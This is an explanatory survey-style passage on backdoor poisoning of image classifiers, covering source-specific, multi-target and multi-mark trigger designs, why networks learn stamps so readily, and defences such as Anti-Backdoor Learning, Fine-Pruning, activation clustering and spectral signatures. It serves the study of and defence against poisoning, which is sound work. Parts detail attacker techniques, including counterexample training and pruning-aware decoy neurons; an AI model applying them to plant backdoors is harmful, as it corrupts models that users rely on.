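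To get a truly source-specific backdoor, the attacker has to add counterexamples. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme for finding backdoors in AI models, built many of its test models this way. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe how its early image models learned to classify artificial traffic signs placed on road scenes. The stamps were coloured polygons on the sign or in the background. TrojAI's trainers put the polygon on signs of the source class and changed their labels, and they also put it on signs of other classes and left those labels correct. The loss then has three parts:

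Σ over clean images of L(F(x), y) + Σ over stamped source images of L(F(x′), t) + Σ over other stamped images of L(F(x′), y)

Suppose the training set contains 500 stamped stop signs with the target label and 500 stamped signs of other types with their correct labels. The stamp alone predicts the target only half the time, so the network has to use the type of sign as well as the stamp to fit both groups. The correctly labeled group adds more visibly stamped images, but checking their labels would reveal no errors.

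Reese and colleagues call such triggers class-conditional, and they call a trigger that works on every class global. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, one of TrojAI's model collections, varied the number of source classes between one, two and all. It contains 1,104 models, half of them backdoored, and each model distinguishes 5 to 25 kinds of sign. The polygon triggers had 3 to 12 sides and a random colour, and they covered 2% to 25% of the image. Even the smallest were larger by area than most of the stamps in the experiments on size. Stamped images made up 1% to 50% of the images in the target class.

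Wang and colleagues had already tried what they call a partial backdoor in 2019, with one source digit and one target digit on MNIST. They report that it worked very well. (It also made their detection method slower, since they had to search for a trigger for each pair of classes.)

TrojAI used the same idea to make triggers depend on location or colour. With a spatial-conditional trigger, the polygon causes a wrong label only in a particular location, such as the bottom left of the sign. With a spectral-conditional trigger, a red polygon may work while the same shape in any other colour has no effect. Reese and colleagues write that the training data often included incorrect or non-functioning triggers on images with correct labels.

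An ordinary stamp may also fail when it moves a few pixels, but an attacker can choose where it stops working by training on counterexamples, which penalise the network for responding to the stamp in the wrong place. Counterexamples can also restrict the stamp's colour. Training on lighter squares with correct labels would presumably have removed the tolerance for lighter greys that Li, Zhai and colleagues found in 2020.

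### Several triggers with separate targets

An attacker may want to choose the target class for each attack. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company where face recognition opens the door to each manager's office. An intruder who wants to enter several offices has to be recognised as several people, which a single all-to-one stamp cannot achieve.

TrojAI put up to four triggers in one model, each with its own source and target class. In some models two triggers shared a source class, so a red polygon might make the model label class 2 images as class 3, while a blue one might make it label them as class 4. Reese and colleagues say they chose four as a compromise, not a hard limit, because more triggers could also mean more ordinary misclassifications that look like backdoors. Models in a later collection, NIST's *image classification sep2022*,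 had zero, one, two or four triggers and up to about 130 classes.

A single network can hold many triggers, each with its own target class. In 2019, Wang and colleagues gave each target its own stamp, with a colour pattern that did not overlap with the others. Their models for MNIST digits (10 classes), German traffic signs (43) and faces (65) could hold a separate trigger for every class without losing clean accuracy. Their largest model recognised 1,283 people, and they tried it with up to 1,000 targets. Average attack success dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the classes, or about 200 people, had a trigger.

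Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models have a maximum capacity for backdoors, but two other effects of adding triggers could lower the average success rate before a network reaches that capacity. Among hundreds of colour patterns in a small stamp, some are bound to be similar, and at a fixed poison rate each trigger gets fewer training examples.

The one-to-N design shows how much similarity between triggers can matter. Mingfu Xue and three co-authors proposed it in 2020. It uses one small square in the bottom right corner and changes its pixels by different amounts, with a separate target for each level of intensity. Since their code was not available, Hou and colleagues wrote their own version and tested it with four targets:

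| Dataset | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy without backdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4 | 90.8 | 94.7 |
| German traffic signs | 76.3 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 88.2 | 98.6 | 99.0 |

On the traffic signs, triggers at four levels of intensity worked 76% of the time, although Wang and colleagues had fitted a separate trigger for each of the 43 classes into one model for the same dataset. The networks and settings differ, and Hou and colleagues had less reason to tune this attack because it was a competitor to their own. Still, the comparison suggests that four similar marks can be harder to learn than dozens of distinct ones. This is to be expected, because the tolerance for lighter greys that helps an attacker with one target makes the network confuse the marks when there are several targets.

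Later attacks have targeted far more than 200 classes. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes an attack that poisons 0.15% of the training data and can target any of the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet task. That is around 1,900 stamped images out of about 1.28 million, or fewer than two per class.

Two examples per trigger are too few to teach a network 1,000 unrelated triggers, so the attack uses the stamp as a code. It describes each class by the features that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, assigns to it, converts these to a string of zeros and ones, and draws the string as a pattern of cells like a QR code. Ten black or white cells give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns. Each cell also appears in the stamps of many classes, so an image stamped for one target can help the network learn the patterns for others. The 2019 experiment had no such shared structure,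 which may be why its success fell at about 200 targets.

The code does not have to be visible. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to design faint changes to the whole image, based on how the classes relate to one another. It also targets all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and reports success rates of up to 91.3% with poison rates as low as 0.16%.

### Several triggers with one target

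Different marks can also lead to the same class. In 2019, Wang and colleagues put nine white squares of 4 by 4 pixels into one traffic-sign model, at the four corners, the four edges and the centre, all with the same target. Each one worked more than 90% of the time. The network may have learned nine separate triggers or a single detector that works in many places, and the success rates don't distinguish between these. For the attacker, the advantage is that covering or cropping one corner leaves eight other places for the stamp. (The extra squares also complicated trigger inversion, which found only one of them per run.)

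Hou and colleagues tested an attack with ten triggers for each of five target classes, 50 in all, and it still succeeded 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10. Their triggers are photographs from the target class, hidden in other images too faintly for a person to see. Although these triggers are not stamps, this result makes it less likely that the number of triggers caused the difficulty with four intensity levels.

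In the designs above, any one of the marks is enough. The N-to-one design, from the same 2020 work as one-to-N, is meant to work only when all the marks are present. That makes an accidental activation less likely, and someone who finds one of the marks cannot use it alone. Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, built a version with three faint marks, one each in the red, green and blue channels:

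| Marks in the test image | CIFAR-10, success (%) | Ten classes of TinyImageNet, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Green only | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Blue only | 25.3 | 23.9 |
| All three | 90.2 | 89.5 |

In Xue and colleagues' experiments, a single mark evidently activated the backdoor on some images, because its success rate exceeded about 10%, the most that a failed attack on ten classes would score. Their conclusion that a single mark cannot activate the backdoor is therefore too strong.

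It is also surprising that the single marks did so badly. No training image contained all three marks. Each poisoned image had just one, with the target label, so a network that fitted the data perfectly would respond to every mark separately. A likely explanation is that the marks were too faint, or the examples too few, for the network to learn any of them well. Suppose each mark adds an amount a to the target's score, and the true class leads by g on a clean image. If

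a < g < 3a

then one mark fails and three succeed. On this account the network adds up weak evidence and never learns a rule that all three marks must be present. The design would then depend on a suitable poison rate, since with more poisoned images a might grow larger than g and each mark would work alone. An attacker who wanted a strict rule could use TrojAI's method and add images that carry only one or two of the marks with their correct labels.

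## Why networks learn a stamp so easily

Under the all-to-one rule, a network only has to detect the stamp, which looks the same every time and always comes with the same label in training. Natural features are much less reliable. Birds differ in colour, pose and size, and many aeroplane pictures also contain wings and blue sky.

### A stamp in a toy classifier

A classifier with two weights is enough to work through an example. Suppose it has to tell birds from trucks. One natural feature, x, is +1 if the picture looks like a bird and −1 if it looks like a truck, and it agrees with the label in 80% of clean images. A second feature, s, is 1 if a certain corner pixel is lit and 0 otherwise. The attacker lights that pixel in 1% of the training images, all of which look like trucks, and labels them "bird". The score z and the probability q of "bird" are

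z = wx + as

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Both weights start at 0. With a step size of 1, each step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes them by

change in w = average of (y − q)x over all images

change in a = 0.01 × average of (1 − q) over stamped images

where y is 1 for images labelled "bird" and 0 for the others.

In the first step q is 0.5 for every image, so w grows by about 0.3 and a by only 0.005. w grows much faster at first because every image contains the natural feature. But w levels off at about 1.39, where the 80% of images that push it up balance the 20% that push it down. The lit pixel never occurs with the label "truck", so nothing pushes a down, and a keeps growing throughout training, although more and more slowly.

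A stamped truck comes out as a bird once a is larger than w. If w is 1.39 from the start, the value of a after t steps is approximately given by

a + e^(a − w) = 0.01t + e^(−w)

and a overtakes w after 214 steps. A stamp of nine pixels needs only 24, because each pixel has its own weight and the nine weights add up.

| Steps | One pixel: weight | One pixel: probability of "bird" | Nine pixels: total weight | Nine pixels: probability of "bird" |
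|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 34% | 3.2 | 86% |
| 200 | 1.3 | 48% | 4.0 | 93% |
| 500 | 2.4 | 74% | 5.1 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 87% | 5.8 | 99% |

At a poison rate of 10%, the nine-pixel stamp is ahead after a single step, with a total weight of 0.45 against about 0.2 for the natural feature. (The comparison is rough, since natural features can cover many pixels too.)

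The same thing happens in real linear classifiers. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) trained one to tell the digits 7 and 1 apart, with 3-by-3 stamps in the bottom right corner of some training images. The poisoned classifier had large weights in that corner, unlike one trained on clean images. The attack made the classifier label stamped 7s as 1s and stamped 1s as 7s, which in a linear classifier requires a different stamp for each digit.

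### Networks that build their own detector

The toy classifier can only put weights on existing pixels, whereas a deep network can also develop new features. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out how much this helps the attacker. They add a trigger of strength α to a share p of the images in one class and flip the labels. Then they compare a linear classifier with one that has a single extra feature:

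f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The direction u determines what the extra feature responds to, and β how much it counts.

In the linear classifier, training gives the trigger a weight roughly proportional to pα. A test image with the trigger multiplies that weight by α again, so the total effect grows with pα². If u points towards the trigger, the squared feature responds with α² instead of α, and the effect grows with pα⁴. Keeping the effect constant while p shrinks therefore requires

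α ∝ p^(−1/2) for the linear classifier

α ∝ p^(−1/4) for the one with the learned feature

With a hundredth as many stamped images, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the other classifier needs one only about three times as strong.

Seddik and Seddik also trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At every poison rate, networks that could change their features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features. This fits *SoK* (2023), where stamp size mattered so much for frozen networks. The exact exponents are less certain for stamps because the proof assumes bell-shaped data and a trigger that adds to the pixels instead of replacing them. The proof also sets u to the best possible direction in advance. When training had to find u, the overlap between u and the trigger was 60% to 95% of the best possible.

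A network can learn the stamp without losing much clean accuracy. In the theory of Seddik and Seddik, the loss in clean accuracy is proportional to p², which is tiny at low poison rates. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* even reports that, for a ResNet-18 with a 2-by-2 corner stamp on 5% of its training images, clean accuracy rose as the stamp in those images became stronger. The toy classifier suggests why. Until a is large, the mislabelled trucks also push down w, the weight of the natural feature. A stronger stamp raises q sooner, and once q is close to 1, these images hardly affect the weights.

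### The early drop in loss

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured how fast networks learn poisoned images. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the training loss separately for poisoned and clean images. For six attacks, including a BadNets stamp and the Purdue group's optimised trigger, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). The loss on clean images fell much more slowly. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned images fell faster at a 10% poison rate than at 5% or 1%.

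Li and colleagues acknowledge that a 2019 study found the opposite, with networks more accurate on clean images early in training. They note that this study tested only simple BadNets attacks, but that does not explain the conflict, because BadNets was also among the attacks their own networks learned fastest.

Both findings could be right at different points in training. In the toy classifier, a stamped truck starts with a loss of 1.61, well above the average of 0.50 for clean images once w has settled. Its loss falls below that average after 35 steps with a nine-pixel stamp and after 311 with a one-pixel stamp, and it also takes longer when the stamp is rarer. A defender will therefore find stamped images among those with the highest loss before this point and among those with the lowest loss afterward.

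Even after the switch, a low loss alone is weak evidence that an image is stamped. Li and colleagues took the 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%) with the lowest loss after 20 epochs, and only 26% of them were stamped. That is better than the 10% expected from a random draw, but by then many clean images had a very low loss too.

Their method therefore changes the loss during the first 20 epochs. If ℓ is the ordinary loss on an image, the network minimises

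sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

Training proceeds as usual while an image's loss is above 0.5, but below that the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images therefore settles around 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the labelled class. According to Li and colleagues, stamped images still fall below this level because their loss drops so much faster. With this change, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all stamped on all three datasets they tested.

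### Unlearning the stamp from a few examples

After isolating these images, Li and colleagues train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy. For the last 20 epochs they minimise

average loss on the remaining images − average loss on the isolated images

so the network unlearns the labels of the isolated images. For the BadNets stamp at a poison rate of 10%, the results were:

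| Dataset | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 0.03 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 100 | 0.9 | 84.4 | 87.8 |

On CIFAR-10, unlearning worked even though about 4,500 stamped images with wrong labels remained in the training set. Deleting the 500 isolated images and retraining from scratch left attack success at 100%. Unlearning probably works so well because all the stamped images rely on the same link between stamp and target. In the toy classifier, that link is the single weight a, and raising the loss on any stamped image reduces a, which weakens the link for all of them.

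The method does worse against a faint pattern blended into the whole picture, an attack that still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that such patterns resemble things in clean images. When the data isn't poisoned, the method still isolates and unlearns 1% of the images, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues also used no augmentation while isolating images. Random crops and flips would probably make a corner stamp slower to learn and its early drop in loss less distinct.

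A stamp that a network learns quickly may still be hard to distinguish inside the network. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracks mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, during training. By this measure, BadNets blends into the model more smoothly than many attacks with invisible triggers. A defender who looks for unusual internal representations might therefore miss a stamp that would be detectable from the training loss.

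### Room for a second rule

Speed aside, a network must be able to follow the attacker's rule without giving up the correct one. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this into a definition. Take a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and suppose that one member labels all real data correctly. The family's memorisation capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs with the following property. Whichever of two labels someone assigns to each set, the family contains a classifier that

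- gives every input in each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with the correct classifier on real data with probability 1.

For a backdoor, the relevant set contains the stamped versions of all images outside the target class. Manoj and Blum prove that some stamp will work if the capacity for such sets is at least 1 and the attacker adds enough stamped images, and that no stamp can work if the capacity is 0. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates both results. Both apply to problems with two classes and a learner that always finds a classifier with no training errors.

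For a linear classifier on MNIST, if clean images use only s of the d available dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. A corner pixel that is always dark is one of these unused dimensions, since its weight can take any value without changing the score of a clean digit. By contrast, the capacity is 0 for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin and whose data fill a convex region around it, because any change to the boundary misclassifies some real inputs.

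The theory predicts that the number of stamped images the attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean images, and that a capacity of k leaves room for k triggers at once. Both predictions match the experiments. But the theory does not predict how fast a network learns a stamp, or whether a white square will work better than a green one. Nearly every large network presumably has some spare capacity, so the theorem cannot explain why AlexNet resisted stamps that worked on VGG.

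The number of stamped images guaranteed to be enough is also far too high to be useful for deep networks. It grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a network with millions of weights, the number would typically be in the millions, while the sunglasses attack needed 57 images. The impossibility result rules out only backdoors that leave behaviour on real data intact, and most attackers would accept a few extra mistakes.

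### Regularisation can squeeze out a small stamp

Capacity in this sense depends on which classifiers a network could represent, but training does not treat them all alike. Most training includes regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, usually by penalising large weights. Adding the penalty

(λ/2)(w² + a²)

to the toy classifier, with λ = 0.01, hardly affects the natural feature, whose weight settles at 1.31 instead of 1.39. The weight of the stamp stops at 0.66, so a stamped truck gets a probability of only 34% for "bird" and the attack fails. A nine-pixel stamp, with the same penalty on each weight, still reaches a total of 2.35 and a probability of 74%. The penalty hurts the single pixel most because only 1% of the images push its weight up.

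Cinà and colleagues studied this trade-off with what they call backdoor learning curves. They minimise

loss on clean images + β × loss on stamped images + λ × penalty

and raise β gradually from 0 to 1. The curve plots the loss on stamped test images against β, so a steep initial drop means that the classifier learns the backdoor easily. For linear and other simple classifiers, the drop was steeper with weak regularisation, more stamped images or a larger stamp. Some settings combined high clean accuracy with low attack success. As in the toy classifier, there were fewer such settings when the stamp was twice as wide.

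The evidence for deep networks is more limited. Cinà and colleagues trained two of them on ten ImageNet classes, using a trigger pattern that covered the whole image instead of a stamp. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack success rate after ten epochs was 42% for ResNet-18 and 72% for the larger ResNet-50. After 50 epochs the rates were 53% and 81%. Larger networks and longer training helped the attacker but also raised clean accuracy slightly, so a defender who chose a smaller network or a shorter run would lose a little clean accuracy.

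The initial slope of the curve, which Cinà and colleagues propose as a measure of vulnerability, hardly distinguished these networks. On a scale from −1 to 1, even their coarsest estimate of the slope was between 0.90 and 0.94 for all eight combinations of network, poison rate and training length, while attack success ranged from 42% to 95%.

Truong and colleagues tried four regularisation methods that constrain a network's outputs or its last internal representation instead of the size of its weights. These usually lowered the attack success rate, but depending on the method, they sometimes left it unchanged or raised it slightly.

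### Is a trigger different from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that if a network learns a stamp the same way as any other useful feature, a defender may have no general way to tell the two apart. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A hat on another kind of object then shifted the model's prediction towards "cat", even though every altered training image was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat. In a second example, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball".

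Reese and colleagues report similar "natural Trojans" from the TrojAI programme. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may come to rely on the grass to identify them, and someone can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about either the attack or the clean data. For an ordinary stamp, a defender can reasonably assume that clean photographs rarely contain exactly the same pixel values in the same place, apart from things like watermarks and printed dates. Needing an assumption is a bigger problem for a defender who wants to catch any possible trigger, including objects such as hats.

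Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with a certain feature when k training images contain it, where the margin is the score of the labelled class minus the highest other score. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. The trigger has to be stronger, by some fixed amount, than every other feature that occurs in the same number of images.

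Researchers added a small red square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as one class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The margin on stamped images rose steadily with the number of stamped images in training, while the margin on clean images did not change.

To find an unknown trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues estimate how much each training image affects the model's output on every other image, and search for a group of images that strongly support one another. They tested the assumption itself on eight attacks, four of them clean-label, with triggers that included a single black pixel and a 3-by-3 black square. In seven of the eight, a randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time.

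The exception was a dirty-label attack with 5% of the images poisoned, where the figure was 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. At that rate, half of CIFAR-10 contains about 1,250 poisoned images. The models had already learned the trigger so well that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99%. A very successful trigger can therefore look weak if the defender measures it on a training set with so many poisoned images that adding another has no effect.

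Removing the most suspicious 10% of the images (20% for the exception) and retraining worked against all eight attacks. The retrained models classified at least 83% of stamped test images correctly, and clean accuracy fell by roughly two to three points in most cases. But the procedure needs 100,000 trained models per dataset, while Anti-Backdoor Learning needs one training run.

The assumption suits an all-to-one stamp, since every stamped example supports the same simple association. It is less obvious for a source-specific backdoor of the TrojAI kind, where the relevant feature is the combination of stamp and source class. Khaddaj and colleagues would answer that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one first. This answer is consistent with their definition, but it would not help a defender whose model still responds to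 the attacker's stamp.

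## Where the trigger is represented inside a trained network

A backdoored network must detect the stamp using its ordinary weights, and in a small network the weights responsible can be visible to the naked eye. In 2017, Gu and colleagues plotted the sixteen 5-by-5 filters in the first layer of each of their backdoored MNIST networks. Both the network with the single-pixel trigger and the one with the pattern of bright pixels had filters that seemed to be dedicated to the trigger.

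They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. They explain that the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, so the network probably built its detector over several layers, from edges and patches of colour to larger shapes. But the three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that they later strengthened for the Swedish test were active only when the sticker was present. (In a convolutional layer, "neuron" often means a channel, the whole grid of responses from one filter.) The other neurons had the same average activity with and without the sticker. The three groups also responded to stickers on Swedish signs after the user had retrained the later layers. But averages over many images can hide weak responses to individual signs, which would explain why strengthening these neurons lowered accuracy on clean signs.

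### Few neurons are enough, but many have to go

In 2019, Wang and colleagues measured how much of a layer the backdoor needs. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much their activation differed between clean and stamped images. When they kept the top 1% and set the rest to zero, the stamp still worked. In one of their face-recognition networks, this layer has only 160 neurons, so the top 1% is one or two neurons.

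The top neurons responded much more strongly to stamped images than to clean ones:

| Network | Average activation, clean images | Average activation, stamped images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| German traffic signs | 42.9 | 304.1 | 7.1 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 137.2 | 1,172.3 | 8.5 |
| Faces, 65 people | 5.4 | 25.9 | 4.8 |
| Trojan Square | 2.1 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
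| Trojan Watermark | 1.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |

On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues had to prune about 30% of the layer's neurons, setting their output to zero, before the ASR fell to nearly 0%. This pruning lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. They attribute the need to prune far more than the top 1% to redundancy, since many lower-ranked neurons also carry some of the trigger's signal.

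Suppose a layer has 500 neurons, and an image's true class outscores the target class by 10. The stamp makes five neurons add 4 each to the target's score and 200 others add 0.2 each. The five strong neurons contribute 20, which is enough to change the prediction by themselves. If a defender removes them, the weak ones still contribute 40, which is also enough. She has to remove 150 of those as well before the stamp's contribution drops to 10. That makes 155 neurons, or 31% of the layer, and many of the weak ones probably also help to classify clean images.

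The 1% result is less impressive than it sounds, because setting the other 99% to zero also removes most of the evidence for the true class, which makes it easier for the stamp to change the prediction. The pruning result does not have this problem. Removing the strongest trigger neurons leaves nearly all the evidence for the true class in place, and the stamp still changes the prediction.

The number of neurons involved also depends on the layer. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, removing at most 8% of its neurons brought the ASR below 1% in all four of their BadNets networks, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points. A likely reason is that a fully connected layer mixes every channel into every neuron, so a signal in a few channels spreads over many neurons one layer later. In the network with 160 neurons in its second-to-last layer, pruning that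 layer reduced clean accuracy especially sharply, from 97.6% to 81.4% by the time the ASR was down to 1.6%.

### Are backdoor neurons dormant on clean images?

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by their response to a trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tries to work without one. It assumes that a backdoor uses the network's spare neurons, which are dormant on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons from the least active upwards until clean accuracy falls below a preset limit.

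Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor stamped images, so removing them has no effect. The next respond only to the trigger, and the ASR drops sharply as they are removed. After that, pruning removes neurons that the network needs for clean images. In their experiments, the ASR dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed, so these networks had a lot of spare capacity. When clean accuracy was allowed to fall by at most four percentage points, pruning reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for a face recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign network with a Post-it note as the trigger.

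Dormant neurons would also explain why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, in which the defender continues training on clean images. A typical neuron computes

a = max(0, w · h + b)

where h is the output of the previous layer, w the neuron's weights and b a constant. If w · h + b is negative for every clean image, a is always 0, and small changes to w do not affect the loss. The training gradient for w is therefore zero. The gradient for the weights leading out of the neuron is also zero, because it is proportional to a. Clean training never touches these weights.

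Fine-Pruning combines the two steps, pruning first and fine-tuning afterwards. The ASRs, in percent, were:

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces, sunglasses | Pruning-aware | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | Pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

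The traffic-sign attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues measure its success as the proportional fall in accuracy. By that measure, the yellow square in the original BadNets study had a success rate of about 9% on a network without a backdoor, because it hid part of the sign. Some of the remaining 28.8% may have the same cause.

The traffic-sign results fit the premise, but the face results do not. If the neurons that detect the sunglasses were dormant on clean faces, fine-tuning should have left them unchanged, yet it removed the backdoor completely. Either those neurons were somewhat active on clean faces, or fine-tuning changed other weights that the backdoor depended on.

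The pruning-aware attack in the table shows that an attacker can deliberately avoid dormant neurons. She trains a clean network, removes its dormant neurons, and trains the rest on stamped images, so clean and stamped images have to share the same neurons. She then puts the removed neurons back as decoys for the defender to prune, with the constant b lowered so that they stay dormant. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the layer were dormant for both clean and stamped images. Pruning alone reduced the ASR only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

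A backdoor therefore doesn't need neurons of its own. Liu and colleagues point out that a neuron can signal the trigger by how strongly it responds, and that a trigger can also work by suppressing neurons that clean images activate. This attack requires control over training, but even ordinary backdoors may rely partly on neurons that clean images activate. The neurons that Wang and colleagues ranked highest were clearly active on clean images, although these neurons were in a later layer. When they applied Fine-Pruning to their traffic-sign network, the network's performance fell rapidly.

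### How stamped images separate from clean ones

Someone who has the training data can look for stamped images instead of backdoor neurons. Take all the training images with the target label. Most are ordinary members of the class, and the rest are stamped images from elsewhere. Let μ_t be the average feature vector of the ordinary ones in a late layer, μ_s the average for clean images of the source class, and d the average change that the stamp causes. The averages of the two groups then differ by

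(μ_s − μ_t) + d

Two defences from 2018 exploit this gap, but their papers explain it differently. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) emphasise the part in brackets. A stamped stop sign still looks like a stop sign, and the network keeps the features that distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs because it needs them to classify clean images. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) emphasise d, arguing that the stamp predicts the label so well that training amplifies its signal from layer to layer.

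Activation clustering proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training image, and group them by label.
3. Compress each group to ten dimensions, because distances become less informative when there are very many.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, a procedure that places each point with the nearer of two centres.
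5. Decide whether one of the clusters consists of stamped images.

Step 5 is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues compared three tests. Size is the cheapest. With 15% of a class stamped, the clusters usually split 85 to 15, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, was less reliable, with values from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. The best test was to retrain without the suspicious cluster and let the new network classify it. The score is

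(number given their own label) / (number given the most common other label)

Stamped clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. The most common other label also usually reveals the source class.

On MNIST, with a small pattern in the bottom right corner and 10% of each class stamped, the clusters separated stamped from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, even though the pattern was the same in every stamped image. In the raw pixels, variation in handwriting outweighs the few corner pixels, but the network has learned to give those pixels a lot of weight. On US traffic signs with a Post-it-like mark, the accuracy was 100% whether 15% or 33% were stamped.

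Chen and colleagues also tried to confuse the method by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and adding stamped 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still separated stamped from clean images with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the class by digit. The network was not trained to tell 7s from 8s, so their features were not far apart. In all these tests, stamped images made up at least 10% of a class. K-means can have trouble isolating a much smaller group, since dividing the large group in half may reduce the distances within clusters more than separating the small one.

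### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for one direction along which the stamped images stick out. For each label they compute the average feature vector R̄ and subtract it from the vector R(x) of every image. They then find v, the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most, and give each image the score

τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The defense removes the highest-scoring images from the training set and retrains the network from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the estimated maximum number of images the attacker could have stamped.

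Suppose a share ε of the images with this label are stamped, and let Δ be the difference between the average features of the stamped and the clean ones. This gap adds

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

to the variance along Δ. If that is large compared with the natural variance, v will point roughly along Δ, and the stamped images, far from the average in that direction, will get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups almost perfectly if

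‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. At ε = 5% the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, but it suggests that rare stamps are harder to find.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a single pixel, an X or an L as the mark. Adding stamped planes to the class "bird" raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Some of the results were:

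| Images and attacker's label | Stamped images | ASR before (%) | Stamped images left | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes, "bird" | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 |
| Planes, "bird" | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Cars, "cat" | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 |
| Cars, "cat" | 500 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Ships, "frog" | 250 | 88.8 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Horses, "deer" | 250 | 99.3 | 0 | 1.1 |

The method worked best where the attack was most successful, because a stamp that the network learned well produced a large gap. In the weaker cases, the few images left were not enough to restore the backdoor. An attacker can't easily evade the method by making the stamp harder to learn, because that also lowers the attack's success rate.

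To catch 250 stamped images with this method, the defender removes about 375 images from each of the ten classes, because she does not know which class is the target. Most of the roughly 3,750 discarded images are clean, but clean accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%. Like activation clustering, the method failed on raw pixels.

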